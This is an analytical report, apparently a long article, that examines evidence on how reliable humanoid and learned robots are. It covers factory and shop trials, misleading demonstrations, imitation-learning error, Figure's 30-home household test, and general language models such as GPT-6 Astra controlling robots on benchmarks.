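The highest published success rates for humanoids come from a tablet factory in Nanchang, China, where G2 robots made by the Chinese company AGIBOT put tablets into testing machines and sort the working ones from the defective ones. In April, AGIBOT (2026) reported a success rate of over 99.9%, with each operation taking about 20 seconds. In a later release, AGIBOT (2026) reported that the robots performed 64,828 tasks with 99.99% success during a six-day livestream in June. That means six or seven failures,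 and the sample is large enough to measure such a low failure rate.

These are the manufacturer's own counts, and a success rate per task leaves out the time when a robot isn't working. AGIBOT reported in April that downtime reduced production by less than 4% over 140 hours, which could still mean more than five hours of downtime. The livestream covered about 64 hours of operation in six days, or less than 11 hours a day, so it did not test round-the-clock operation.

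Car factories are trying humanoids too. *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单* (辛, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, reports that the Figure 03 robot sorted complex parts at a BMW plant in mid-2026. It adds that Elon Musk said in January that Tesla's Optimus robots could not yet do really useful factory work. ITHome's *小米机器人首次完成汽车工厂8小时产线级作业验证* (2026) names SAIC, Chery, XPeng, NIO and Changan among the Chinese carmakers bringing in humanoids. It lists fitting wiring harnesses as one of two jobs that will remain difficult in the short term, consistent with Epoch AI's low rating for cables.

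Humanoids are usually slower than the people they work beside. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) cites a January report that they work about half as fast. A robot can make up for this by working longer, since 20 hours at half speed equals 10 hours of human work. In a one-hour demonstration, Figure's package-sorting robot worked at about a quarter of an average worker's speed, so 20 hours of its work would equal only five hours of a person's.

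Most humanoids sold so far do not do this kind of work. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026) cites estimates by the research firm Counterpoint that companies shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Over 60% went to entertainment, education and data collection. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, which together make about 4,000 robots.

### Xiaomi's eight-hour shift

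Xiaomi has published several updates on the humanoid robots in its electric car factory. In March 2026, two robots loading self-tapping nuts completed about 90% of their tasks in a supervised three-hour trial, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026). 辛 reports that by July the success rate at that station had risen from 90.2% to 98%, one percentage point below the rate for human workers. The robots were therefore failing about twice as often as people. Parolari (2026), in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela*, adds that the 98% applied to one task and that the robots still needed human intervention.

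In November, Xiaomi announced that its robots had worked an eight-hour shift for the first time, but at a different station, where they moved side covers for the car's centre console from bins to racks. In July, the success rate for that task was 90%. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) reports that the shift met a full day's production requirements and that the robots corrected their own errors. According to Maxam's *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (2026), Xiaomi also says nobody had to intervene, but it did not publish the number of parts handled or the shift's success rate.

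Parolari reports that Xiaomi's robots follow 76-second cycles, so an eight-hour shift contains about 380 of them. If the robots made one attempt per cycle, they would fail about 38 times at July's 90% success rate. To finish the shift without help, they must have become much more reliable since July or recovered from most of their failures. Recovery is plausible, because the robots' software can sense resistance when a part won't go in, adjust the angle and try again. A count of retries would show how much of the improvement came from recovery.

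Xiaomi didn't explain how it kept the batteries charged either. According to a blog post that Maxam cites, there were two charging stops, at about three and six hours.

### Six robots in a Shanghai convenience store

A working shop is less predictable than a factory. Ren Guanghui, a vice president at AGIBOT's research centre, pointed out that a robot restocking a shelf can block the place where another robot collects orders, causing a chain of delays.

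At 10 a.m. on 2 November 2026, AGIBOT put six G2 humanoids to work in a convenience store in Shanghai's Xuhui district for 24 hours and streamed the trial live. The store stayed open to ordinary customers, and AGIBOT invited inspectors to make the work harder. Participants asked the robots to tell sugary Coke from sugar-free, put obstacles in their way, and shook a food container while a robot was trying to pick something out of it. Gasgoo gives the results for each robot:

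| Robot's job | Tasks completed | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Greeter | 683 customers greeted | Passed, with the best customer rating |
| Clerk | 369 orders | Passed, after coping with rushes and sudden cancellations |
| Barista | 147 coffees | Passed, with consistent quality |
| Hot-food server | 126 meals | Passed, though it occasionally dropped a corn cob |
| Restocker | 277 patrols and restocks | Failed, because it was slow and rarely started tasks itself |
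| Cleaner | 128 tables cleared | Failed, because it wandered out of the store |

These add up to AGIBOT's headline total of 1,730 tasks, 39% of which were greetings. The other five robots completed 1,047 tasks, each averaging one every seven minutes. Some of the restocking robot's tasks were patrols. Demand probably limited this rate, at least overnight, when few people buy coffee.

The two robots that failed the assessment had not broken down. The restocker could put goods on shelves but seldom started without being prompted, so someone has to keep telling it when to work. According to TechSpot, the cleaner came across a full bin during the night shift, left its planned route and ended up outside. Gasgoo attributes this to poor positional stability, but the full bin suggests that the robot also lacked a sensible response to a common problem. A virtual boundary at the door would have kept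 it in the shop, but someone would still have had to empty the bin.

The livestream makes it much harder to hide a long breakdown, but viewers cannot see whether someone is controlling a robot remotely. TechSpot notes that its source for the trial did not specify whether any of the robots needed charging breaks, maintenance or human help. The trial is good evidence that humanoids can do useful work in a real shop for a day, but much weaker evidence that they can do it without staff.

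### How much do the surroundings contribute?

Vulcan works in a zone without people, so it does not have to watch for a hand reaching into the same shelf. Staff do the parts of the job that Vulcan and Stretch cannot. In the tablet factory, the robots put similar objects into the same testing machines thousands of times. All these arrangements reduce the variety of situations the robots have to handle.

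Robots are less reliable when their tasks vary more. Rivière and Denain report that a Google DeepMind robot laced shoes 70% of the time in an easy version of the task and 40% in a messy one, even though the developers used more training examples for the messy version. Physical Intelligence, whose models can fold laundry in unfamiliar homes, reported 95% success with T-shirts and shorts but 75% with harder items such as jeans.

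Keeping people away also makes failures less dangerous. South Korea has approved a trial in which 20 humanoid robots will share factory workspaces with people, TechSpot reports. The trial needed an exemption from the country's rules on safety barriers, and the robots must have extra safeguards.

A factory owner can make a robot reliable by simplifying the workplace. A building contractor has much less control over a construction site, which changes every day. Rivière and Denain also argue that a purpose-built machine will outperform a more general robot that has learned only one task. The economic case for humanoids in factories therefore depends on how cheaply they can switch between tasks.

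AGIBOT says its tablet-handling robots need no custom tooling, can handle several tablet models on the same line, and take 36 hours to integrate into the line. But in the same press release, a manager at Longcheer, which runs the factory, says integration took four months. The shorter figure may cover only the final installation. If each new task takes four months, a factory would save much less by moving robots to new tasks than the 36-hour figure suggests.

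### How demonstrations can mislead

A short video is poor evidence of reliability because the company chooses which attempt to show. If a robot succeeds in one of every five attempts on average, a company that films ten attempts has an 89% chance of recording at least one success.

Longer uncut videos are better, but they may still be too short to show how dependable a robot is. In July, Xiaomi released 15 minutes of uninterrupted footage of a robot sorting side covers. At one attempt every 76 seconds, that is about 12 attempts, and a robot with a 90% success rate would have a 28% chance of completing all 12. Figure's uncut package-sorting video is more informative because it lasts an hour and shows the robot struggling and recovering.

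Editing can also hide how slow a robot is. The robotics company SkildAI varied the playback speed in a video of a robot putting earphones into their case, which made it hard for Rivière and Denain to judge the robot's real speed. They found that companies often speed up videos of robots tidying bedrooms, by up to ten times.

When teleoperation is hidden, viewers credit the robot with decisions that a person made. Rivière and Denain concluded that a video of 1X's home robot Neo watering plants did not appear to show autonomous work. By contrast, AGIBOT (2026) disclosed that a boxing demonstration at WAIC 2026, an AI conference in Shanghai, used teleoperation. The robot showed coordination and quick responses, but its operator chose the punches.

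People can also help by preparing the scene. In a furniture assembly demonstration at the University of California, Berkeley, a robot positioned planks for a shelf while a person did all the screwing, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to grip. Help is harder to spot when someone resets the scene between attempts. If a person smooths out the next towel each time, the robot never has to deal with a crumpled one. Rivière and Denain suspect that many demonstrations depend on extensive resets.

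Selective reporting has also affected RoboArena, a public benchmark in which volunteers compare pairs of policies (the software that controls a robot). The blogger itcanthink reports in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* that some teams volunteered but often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. If a team drops the comparisons that its own policy is losing, it raises its ranking without improving its robot.

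### What should an intervention log contain?

A good log would let a buyer work out how much human labour a robot still needs. eWeek's *Xiaomi Puts Humanoid Robots on a Factory Clock* lists what was missing from one of Xiaomi's early updates, including how often operators stepped in, how long the robots ran, and what they did when a part was misaligned. For the store trial, AGIBOT says it tracked first-attempt success, human takeovers, recovery time and availability, which would answer many of the same questions. A fuller log would include:

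| Entry | Why a buyer needs it |
|---|---|
| Scheduled, working and charging hours | To calculate availability |
| Every attempt, including abandoned ones, with first-attempt successes marked | To separate reliable work from repeated retries |
| The time, length and cause of each intervention, and whether it was advice, teleoperation or physical help | To estimate staffing |
| Who noticed each problem, the robot or a person | To decide whether anyone has to watch |
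| Every reset of the objects or the workspace | To count work that people do between tasks |
| Changes in parts, lighting, layout and software | To judge whether the results apply to another site |

Companies could easily overlook the entry on who noticed the problem. Suppose two robots have the same success rate, and each needs ten two-minute interventions in an eight-hour shift, or 20 minutes of recorded help. The first detects all ten problems and calls for help, so its attendant can do other work in between. The second carries on until a person notices that something is wrong, so someone has to watch it for the whole shift.

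## How well do models trained on robot data cope with unfamiliar places?

Robots running the best of these models can now do some chores in homes they have never entered, but they fail much more often than the best warehouse robots. In a September 2026 test, Figure's humanoids completed 56% of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes. Unfamiliar surroundings probably cause only a minority of the failures, because similar models also fail often in places where their developers trained them.

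### From camera image to movement

When a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model is told to bring a cup, its software gives the model the instruction, the latest camera images and usually the current angles of the robot's joints. The first part of the model is a vision-language model that developers trained on a huge collection of images and text, so it can link the word "cup" to the right patch of pixels even if the robot's training data never included that cup. A second part, the action head, converts the result into a "chunk" of movement, such as 25 arm positions covering the next half second. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

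*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) describes several such models, including Physical Intelligence's π0, whose vision-language part has 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and whose action head has 300 million. The robots these models control typically need 10 to 50 commands a second. π0 can output up to 50, while OpenVLA, an earlier open-source model, managed only three to five. Figure's *Helix* describes another way to get enough speed, in which a slower network interprets the scene and the instruction while a faster one outputs actions 200 times a second.

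Merging perception, planning and control into one network saves engineers a lot of work, but it makes failures harder to trace because there may be no explicit estimate of an object's position to check. Many of these models also have no memory of earlier images, so a robot shaking a bag to settle its contents can't tell whether it has shaken the bag once or ten times.

### Why small errors grow

Most of these models learn by imitation. A person teleoperates the robot through a task, often hundreds of times, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Developers then train the model to respond to similar images with the movement the person made.

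The recordings mostly show the task going well. If the robot's hand drifts a centimetre to the left of where the person's hand would have been, the cameras show a scene slightly different from anything in the data. The network's next movement is then more likely to be wrong, which can take the hand further from familiar positions.

A simple model shows how quickly this can get out of hand. Suppose the robot makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar situations, and that after its first mistake it gets every later step wrong. By step t, the chance that it has already gone wrong is about tε. Adding this up over a task of T steps gives the expected number of wrong steps:

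ε + 2ε + 3ε + … + Tε ≈ εT²/2

This approximation works while εT is small. With one mistake in 1,000 steps, a 100-step task has about 5 wrong steps on average and a 200-step task has about 19, so doubling the task's length almost quadruples the error. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the total error of a copied policy can grow with the square of the task's length. This is the worst case, and a robot that happens to drift back to familiar positions will do better.

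If the robot could recover from each mistake within one step, the same error rate would give only 0.1 wrong steps in 100 and 0.2 in 200. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to get closer to this. Developers let the trained policy control the robot and record the situations it gets into. An expert supplies the correct action for each one, and the developers add these examples to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. The data gradually comes to include examples of how to correct the robot's own mistakes, which the original demonstrations did not contain.

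DAgger's total error grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square, if the expert could recover from any single mistake with limited further error. The guarantee does not cover irreversible mistakes, however many corrections the expert supplies.

Two other methods help. A model that outputs movements in chunks makes fewer separate decisions, so it has fewer chances to drift. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from the results of its own attempts.

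### Physical Intelligence's tests in new homes

Developers used to test most of these models in the same rooms where they had collected the training data. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested Physical Intelligence's next model only in places absent from its training data. They made quantitative comparisons in mock homes, where they could set up the same scene repeatedly, and ran the final test in three real homes. The robot had to complete chores with several stages, such as tidying a kitchen.

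They also varied the number of places in the training data. With data from about 100 places, the model did roughly as well in the test homes as a version trained on data from those homes. A company that has trained a robot in 100 homes may therefore gain little by collecting more data in each customer's kitchen, at least for the chores in that test.

A year later, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) described a model that takes more detailed prompts. As well as naming the task, a prompt can describe how to do it, include a generated picture of how the scene should look at the next stage, and give information about the recorded attempts, such as their quality. This lets developers use a wider mixture of data, including data from other robots and from people. The model can follow instructions for tasks with several stages in unfamiliar kitchens, including tasks that use appliances. It can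 also make a robot fold laundry when the training data contain no examples of that robot doing so. The laundry result involves a new robot rather than a new place, but it matters commercially because a company that changes its hardware would not have to start collecting data again.

### Figure's test in 30 homes

Figure's test of its Helix 2.5 model involved far more homes. The company rented 30 in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) gives the number of successes for each task, with and without pretraining on Index, Figure's collection of data on human behaviour:

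| Task | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

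Figure's text gives the overall rate without Index as 9%, although its own counts work out at 8.3%.

Figure called the test "zero-shot", which applies to the homes and objects but not to the chores. The company had trained a separate version of the model for each chore. It collected no data in the 30 homes, and it checked that the test's toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the training data for the chores. It did not change any version during the test.

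The scoring was strict. A robot that put away 14 of 15 toys got no credit, and any safety intervention counted as a failure. The evaluation was also blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). But the time limits were generous, at one minute per toy and three minutes per towel.

All-or-nothing scoring understates how well the robots handle single objects. If each fold succeeds or fails independently, a 62% chance of folding all four towels implies about an 89% chance for each one. The same calculation gives about 94% for each toy. All-or-nothing scoring also makes the gain from Index look larger. Without Index, the chance of folding a single towel was about 54%, so a rise of about two-thirds in the success rate per towel produced the sevenfold improvement in completed towel tasks.

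The comparison is still good evidence that pretraining on human behaviour helps. Both versions had the same design, chore training data and test conditions, and the difference in their results is far too large to be luck. But the version without Index had no pretraining at all, whereas Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from an existing vision-language model, as most of its competitors do. A comparison with a model like that would show whether Index adds more than ordinary pretraining.

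The robots may also have been trained on many examples of the three chores. Each chore made up at most 1.9% of the Index data used in pretraining, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. But Figure's *Introducing Index* reports more than 16 million uploaded videos, and 1.9% of that would be about 300,000.

### Did the robots generalise?

Competitors bluntly criticised the result. In 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), Tony Zhao, co-founder of the household robot company Sunday Robotics, argues that robots must both generalise and be reliable to do useful work, and that these robots failed almost half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, co-founder of the robot control company Synapticon, says the figures prove that imitation learning does not generalise, because a system that generalises would work in a new place every time.

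Zhao is right about reliability. Sunday's own robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. Each trial covered only one garment, but at that rate the robot would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, compared with 62% in Figure's four-towel trials. The comparison is rough because the two companies used different robots and fabrics.

Ensslen's definition combines two questions that should be separate. A robot could fail 44% of the time because the home is new, or because making a bed is hard for it anywhere. Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy trained on data from the test site. The older policy needed twice as much task data to reach a comparable success rate. If a robot trained on site does no better, much of the remaining failure comes from the chore itself. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show exactly how much.

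The 30 homes were also easier than most customers' homes would be. Figure brought its own toys, towels and bedding, and staff scattered or crumpled them before each trial. Li Yuan, who wrote the 极客公园 article, thought the homes in the video still looked like 30 well-lit showrooms. Nobody tested how the robot would respond if a child took a toy back out of the basket.

We can't conclude much from the footage either. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, posted four hours of video from the homes. That averages 34 seconds for each of the 420 trials, which is much too short for folding four towels, so the video must be a selection or have been sped up.

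*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, a 2025 study by the Toyota Research Institute, is more useful as an outside check on pretraining. The institute pretrained policies on a wide range of tasks, fine-tuned them for particular ones, and compared them with specialist policies trained on a single task. It used blind, randomised trials on real robots and many more trials in simulation. The pretrained policies were generally more successful, coped better with changed conditions, and needed a fraction of the data to learn a new task. This agrees with Figure's finding that pretraining helps, but the policies still needed examples of each new task.

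Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2026 gives a much lower figure for household robots, 12%. It appears to be the share of tasks that the best entry completed in a contest based on BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of long household activities. If so, it is weak evidence of how often real robots fail in real homes. It also can't be compared directly with Figure's 56%, because the simulated activities are more varied and many take longer.

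### How the robots fail in independent tests

Zhang and colleagues tested four models on a two-armed robot in their laboratory at Macquarie University in Australia. The robot had to wipe a plate with a sponge, take the lid off a pot and put a sponge inside, unzip a laptop bag, and fold a pair of shorts. They first left the objects where the training data had them, then moved them at random, and finally also replaced them with objects the models had not been trained on. The average success rates over the four tasks were:

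| Model | Familiar objects and positions | Familiar objects, new positions | New objects and positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 72.3% | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| ACT | 48.3% | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| RDT-1B | 13.5% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.0% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

ACT is a small specialist model that learns one task from scratch and does not take instructions. It wiped the familiar plate almost as reliably as the pretrained π0 (86% against 87%), but with new plates in new positions it succeeded only 12% of the time, compared with 81% for π0. On this easy task, pretraining therefore seems to have made a large difference only when conditions changed.

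RDT-1B and OpenVLA-OFT were also pretrained on about a million demonstrations each, yet they did badly throughout. One possible reason is that the researchers fine-tuned them on all the tasks together but trained π0 separately for each task. The paper reports 50 trials for each test, but some of its percentages, including 87%, are impossible with exactly that number, so small differences in the results deserve little weight.

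Even π0 failed 27.7% of the time with familiar objects in familiar positions, and 41.5% of the time when both were new. About two-thirds of its failures under the hardest conditions would therefore be expected even if nothing were new. But the lighting, table and white background never changed, so the experiment didn't test new places.

Many failures were near misses. When objects had moved, RDT-1B and OpenVLA-OFT brought the gripper to roughly the right place about 80% of the time, but then often missed the grasp by less than a centimetre. The robots also opened their grippers too early or too late, dropping objects beside the pot. On longer tasks, errors accumulated, as imitation learning theory predicts, and the robots drifted off course, especially when an arm blocked a camera's view. Occasionally a robot did the wrong task. In one trial, a robot told to put the sponge in the pot began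 wiping a plate instead.

The amount of data can matter a lot. On a shorts-folding task, all four models failed every time with 100 demonstrations. With 200, π0 succeeded 52% of the time, while the other three still failed every time.

Engineers at Siemens had much more data for a single task, but they still fell short of what the factory needed. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 to pack accessories at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot had to pick a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile of similar bags, put it in the gap beside a product in a cardboard box, and press it down so the box would close.

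The team made the job as orderly as it could by fixing the box and the bin in place, adding lights, and designing fingertips for handling plastic. After practising in a laboratory, it recorded 2,535 demonstrations in the factory, about ten hours of data, starting with easy piles and moving on to dense, jumbled ones. The policy had to reach 70% success at each stage before the team made the task harder.

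The final success rate did not meet expectations. In the two trials with fully jumbled bags, the failures included:

| Problem | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Contents of the bag left on top of the product | 65% |
| More than one bag picked up | 23% |
| Bag not fully inserted in the box | 15% |
| Poor or failed grasp | 15% |

Some attempts had more than one problem. The paper's percentages for the separate trials suggest that each trial had 13 failures. Each bin held 30 bags, so the success rate would be roughly 57%. The robot worked in the same cell and with the same kind of bag as in its training data, so an unfamiliar place can't explain the result.

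Poor camera views caused a large share of the failures. The camera on the robot's wrist often couldn't see into the gap in the box, and small parts could hide under the manual. Better cameras might quickly fix some of these failures. Other problems came from the way the robot learned. Zhu and colleagues gave up on having it shake the bag, partly because the model had no memory, and let gravity settle the contents instead.

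The team also ran into the problem that DAgger addresses. To teach recovery, staff steered the robot into a bad position by remote control and then recorded how to get out of it. They collected 242 of these examples, but the staged mistakes may not have matched the policy's own. The team recommends letting the policy run until it gets into trouble and then having a person take over, which would be much closer to DAgger.

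### Is there enough data?

In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, put the gap between the training data available for robots and for language models at 100,000 years, roughly the time a person would need to read all the text used to train a large language model. (Reading ten trillion words at 200 words a minute, without stopping, would take about 95,000 years.) Teleoperation can't close a gap that large, because an hour of work by one person produces at most an hour of data.

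Recent robot datasets support the estimate. π0 used more than 10,000 hours of robot data, and *RDT2* collected over 10,000 hours of demonstrations with a hand-held device that people can carry between homes without a robot. Ten thousand hours is just under 14 months.

Figure is trying to close the gap by paying people to film themselves doing chores. According to its page on Index, people upload 30 minutes of video every second, which adds up to 4.9 years of footage a day. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years would take about 56 years. Figure also says it is on a path to expand the project a hundredfold. If uploads grew that much, collecting the same amount would take less than seven months. In late September, Koetsier (2026) already reported about 55 minutes of video a second in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*.

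So the gap in hours may close much faster than Goldberg's figure suggests, but an hour of human video is less useful for training a robot than an hour of robot data. A video shows a hand folding a towel without recording the motor commands that would make a robot's hand do the same. Physical Intelligence found that a model with no robot pretraining represented human and robot data completely separately. As the robot data became more diverse, the two representations increasingly overlapped, and the model did better on tests of generalisation. This suggests that developers need varied robot data before they can get much out of human video. Figure's result suggests otherwise, since the company pretrained Helix 2.5 on Index alone and added task data afterwards.

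Robots may also need much less data than language models. Helix 2.5 reached 56% with a small fraction of 100,000 years of video. Figure reports that as it increased the Index data eightfold, the model's errors in predicting the robot's next movement fell smoothly with each doubling. It used the three smaller training runs to predict the result of the largest, and missed by 0.54% of the total change.

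That result is promising, but it comes from four training runs and measures prediction error, not completed chores. Success can respond unevenly to more data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the shorts, doubling the data took π0 from 0% to 52% and did nothing for the other models. Koetsier asks whether Figure could reach 95% in a few more months. To do so, it would have to eliminate almost nine in ten of the current failures, and we can't tell from a smooth curve of prediction errors how much data that would take.

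Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, then collecting data while they work. Warehouse robots and Waymo's cars already do this. This approach is harder to apply to a household robot that fails at almost half its chores, because few people would pay to have it in their home while it learns.

### Can a robot learn dexterity from video?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, doubts that more video would be enough. In the 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that skilled handling depends on touch, which video doesn't record. A human hand has thousands of sensors for pressure, vibration and skin stretch, and people with numb fingertips struggle with simple tasks such as lighting a match, even though they can see. Engineers have spent decades learning to record and process images and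 speech, but they have no comparable tradition for touch.

Robots have made some progress on this since Brooks wrote the essay. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, touch sensors and cameras in the robot's palms allow it to pick out single pills and push precise amounts of liquid from a syringe. Both tasks are much more delicate than putting toys in a basket. However, these are a manufacturer's demonstrations, and the robot's success may be partly due to the palm cameras rather than the touch sensors.

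In the 30 homes, robots pretrained on human video could make beds and fold towels at least some of the time, which shows that some useful chores don't need much touch data in pretraining. But these chores tolerate rough handling. Squeezing a towel too hard doesn't damage it, and a pillow can land a few centimetres off target.

Brooks's argument fits the factory's bags better. Zhu and colleagues blame poor camera views for many of the failures, and a robot that picks up two transparent bags has plainly failed to see where one ends and the other begins. A person with the same poor view would probably feel the extra layer of plastic, or notice a cable catching on the manual, and adjust their grip. Adding a camera is cheaper, so it makes sense to try that first, but it won't help where the robot's fingers hide the object, as they often do with a zip or a small connector.

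## Can general-purpose language models control robots?

General-purpose language models can now control robots well enough to pick up and place rigid objects in most attempts, if given enough time. Since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, such models have overtaken robot-trained models on several benchmarks. They still fail most tasks that need a tight fit or quick reactions, and they can take an hour to work out a minute of movement.

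### Three ways to run a robot

Language models were helping to run robots before ChatGPT. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes SayCan, a Google system from April 2022 in which a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps and separate software moved the robot. Language-model agents now produce the movements too, and *Embodied First Exam* lets them choose among three ways of producing them.

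With direct control, the model receives camera images, outputs one movement or a short series, and then receives new images. An agent can instead write a program, such as a planner that calculates the arm's path, and let the program move the robot. It can also train a small network as the controller by having it practise the skill on a simulated copy of the robot.

Direct control is flexible but slow, while a program or a trained controller can react many times a second to the situations it covers. Agents mostly chose the method that suited the simulation's timing. Of the attempts that *Embodied First Exam* sampled, 61% used direct control when the simulation paused between commands, and 97% used a program when it kept running.

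Few agents trained a controller, but training one was the only approach that won a simulated football match between humanoids. Agents with a graphics processor and a training library trained a controller in 17 of 20 attempts and won in four of those. Agents without these tools wrote the walking movements by hand and won in none of their 20 attempts.

### One attempt, from camera image to correction

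*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested direct control on RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. In one simulated task, a two-armed robot has to put tubes in a rack. The model starts with the instruction, a description of the task and its scoring, images from three cameras, and the current position of each gripper. It replies with a target, such as a new position and angle for the left gripper.

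Conventional software checks whether the arm can reach the target, calculates the joint angles and plans a path. If the target is out of reach, the software returns an error and the robot doesn't move. Otherwise the arm moves, and the model receives new images and a measurement of how far the gripper ended up from the target, so it can correct the gripper's position with its next command. The model keeps a written history of the whole attempt, but only the two most recent sets of images.

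In one attempt, the tube in the robot's gripper blocked the camera's view of the rack. Following advice in the general instructions, the model moved the other arm so that its wrist camera could see the rack. The correction was sensible, but the model failed all 50 attempts at the tube task.

Experiments on RoboColiseum, another simulated testing platform, removed parts of this loop to measure each one's contribution. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that without the measurement of how far each movement had missed, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80% and the average time per attempt rose from 32.5 to 58 minutes. The agent put a block in a box in all four layouts when it had a history of its actions, but in only two without one. In the other two, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed placement.

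The loop also needs clear images. When the RoboColiseum team added noise or covered part of the lens, every model's score fell, by 0.20 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 0.26 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 0.32 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.77 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Robots working in smoke, dust or glare would have this problem far more often than robots at a laboratory table.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

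Two months before GPT-6 Astra came out, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models on robots ranging from simple simulated machines to a real four-legged Unitree Go2. On LIBERO-40, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the models made partial progress but completed no more than 5.5% of the tasks.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Williams reports that its skill at 3D modelling made people wonder whether it could control robots. The following week, OpenAI employee Thijs Simonian connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, with impressive results by the fifth try. Robocurve, a Y Combinator start-up that evaluates models on real robots, also ran an early test. GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according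 to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then ran the model on all 42 simulated RoboDojo tasks, with 50 attempts at each. It succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, using the same control software. The best of 40 robot-trained models, DM0.5, reached 19.3%. The model's lead over DM0.5 is small, and the robot-trained models did not have the task descriptions that the language models received.

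The results for individual tasks differ much more:

| Simulated task | GPT-6 Astra | Best robot-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arranging digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solving an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Pouring liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Inserting tubes | 0% | 59% |
| Building a tower | 2% | 79% |

GPT-6 Astra did well when the hard part of a task was working out what to do, but badly when it was the movement itself. For example, while building one tower, the robot knocked over the existing blocks as it reached for the next one.

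Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had nearly equal overall scores on RoboColiseum, at 76.3% and 76.0%. As in the earlier results, the language models beat robot-trained ones at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than Paimon, a specialist model, at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. In one test, an agent recognised a cooking pot but picked it up awkwardly. When the researchers added a hint about how to hold it, the robot lifted it steadily with both hands.

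### How much do help and extra time add?

The SenseTime-led report *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* shows that GPT-6 Astra's score depends heavily on the help it gets. Before each test, the model used recorded demonstrations of the task to write itself a package of notes, reference movements and code. The researchers then froze the package, so the model could not learn from one attempt to the next. In a separate experiment, GPT-6 Astra accepted, changed or rejected movements proposed by π0.5, Physical Intelligence's robot-trained model.

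| Conditions on RoboDojo's simulated tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| π0.5 carrying out GPT-6 Astra's instructions unchecked | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 15.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra with the package | 29.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra with the package, reviewing π0.5's movements | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra with the package and up to ten times the usual steps | 81.9% |

The second row shows that giving π0.5 a smarter planner did not help by itself. Performance improved when GPT-6 Astra checked the movements before the robot made them. The model's score without help (15.6%) is lower than the 22.5% that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found on the same benchmark, probably because the two teams connected the model to the robot differently.

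With the package and extra steps, GPT-6 Astra scored more than 95% on several other simulated benchmarks. But the package helped less the more the tasks differed from the demonstrations, and RoboDojo's open-ended tasks, which had no demonstrations, had the lowest success rate of any group. A single demonstration may not be enough either. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave the model one example of each task, its overall success rate was slightly lower than without one.

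These near-perfect scores therefore come from tasks with recorded examples and cheap mistakes. A robot in an unfamiliar home would often have neither.

### The Embodied First Exam

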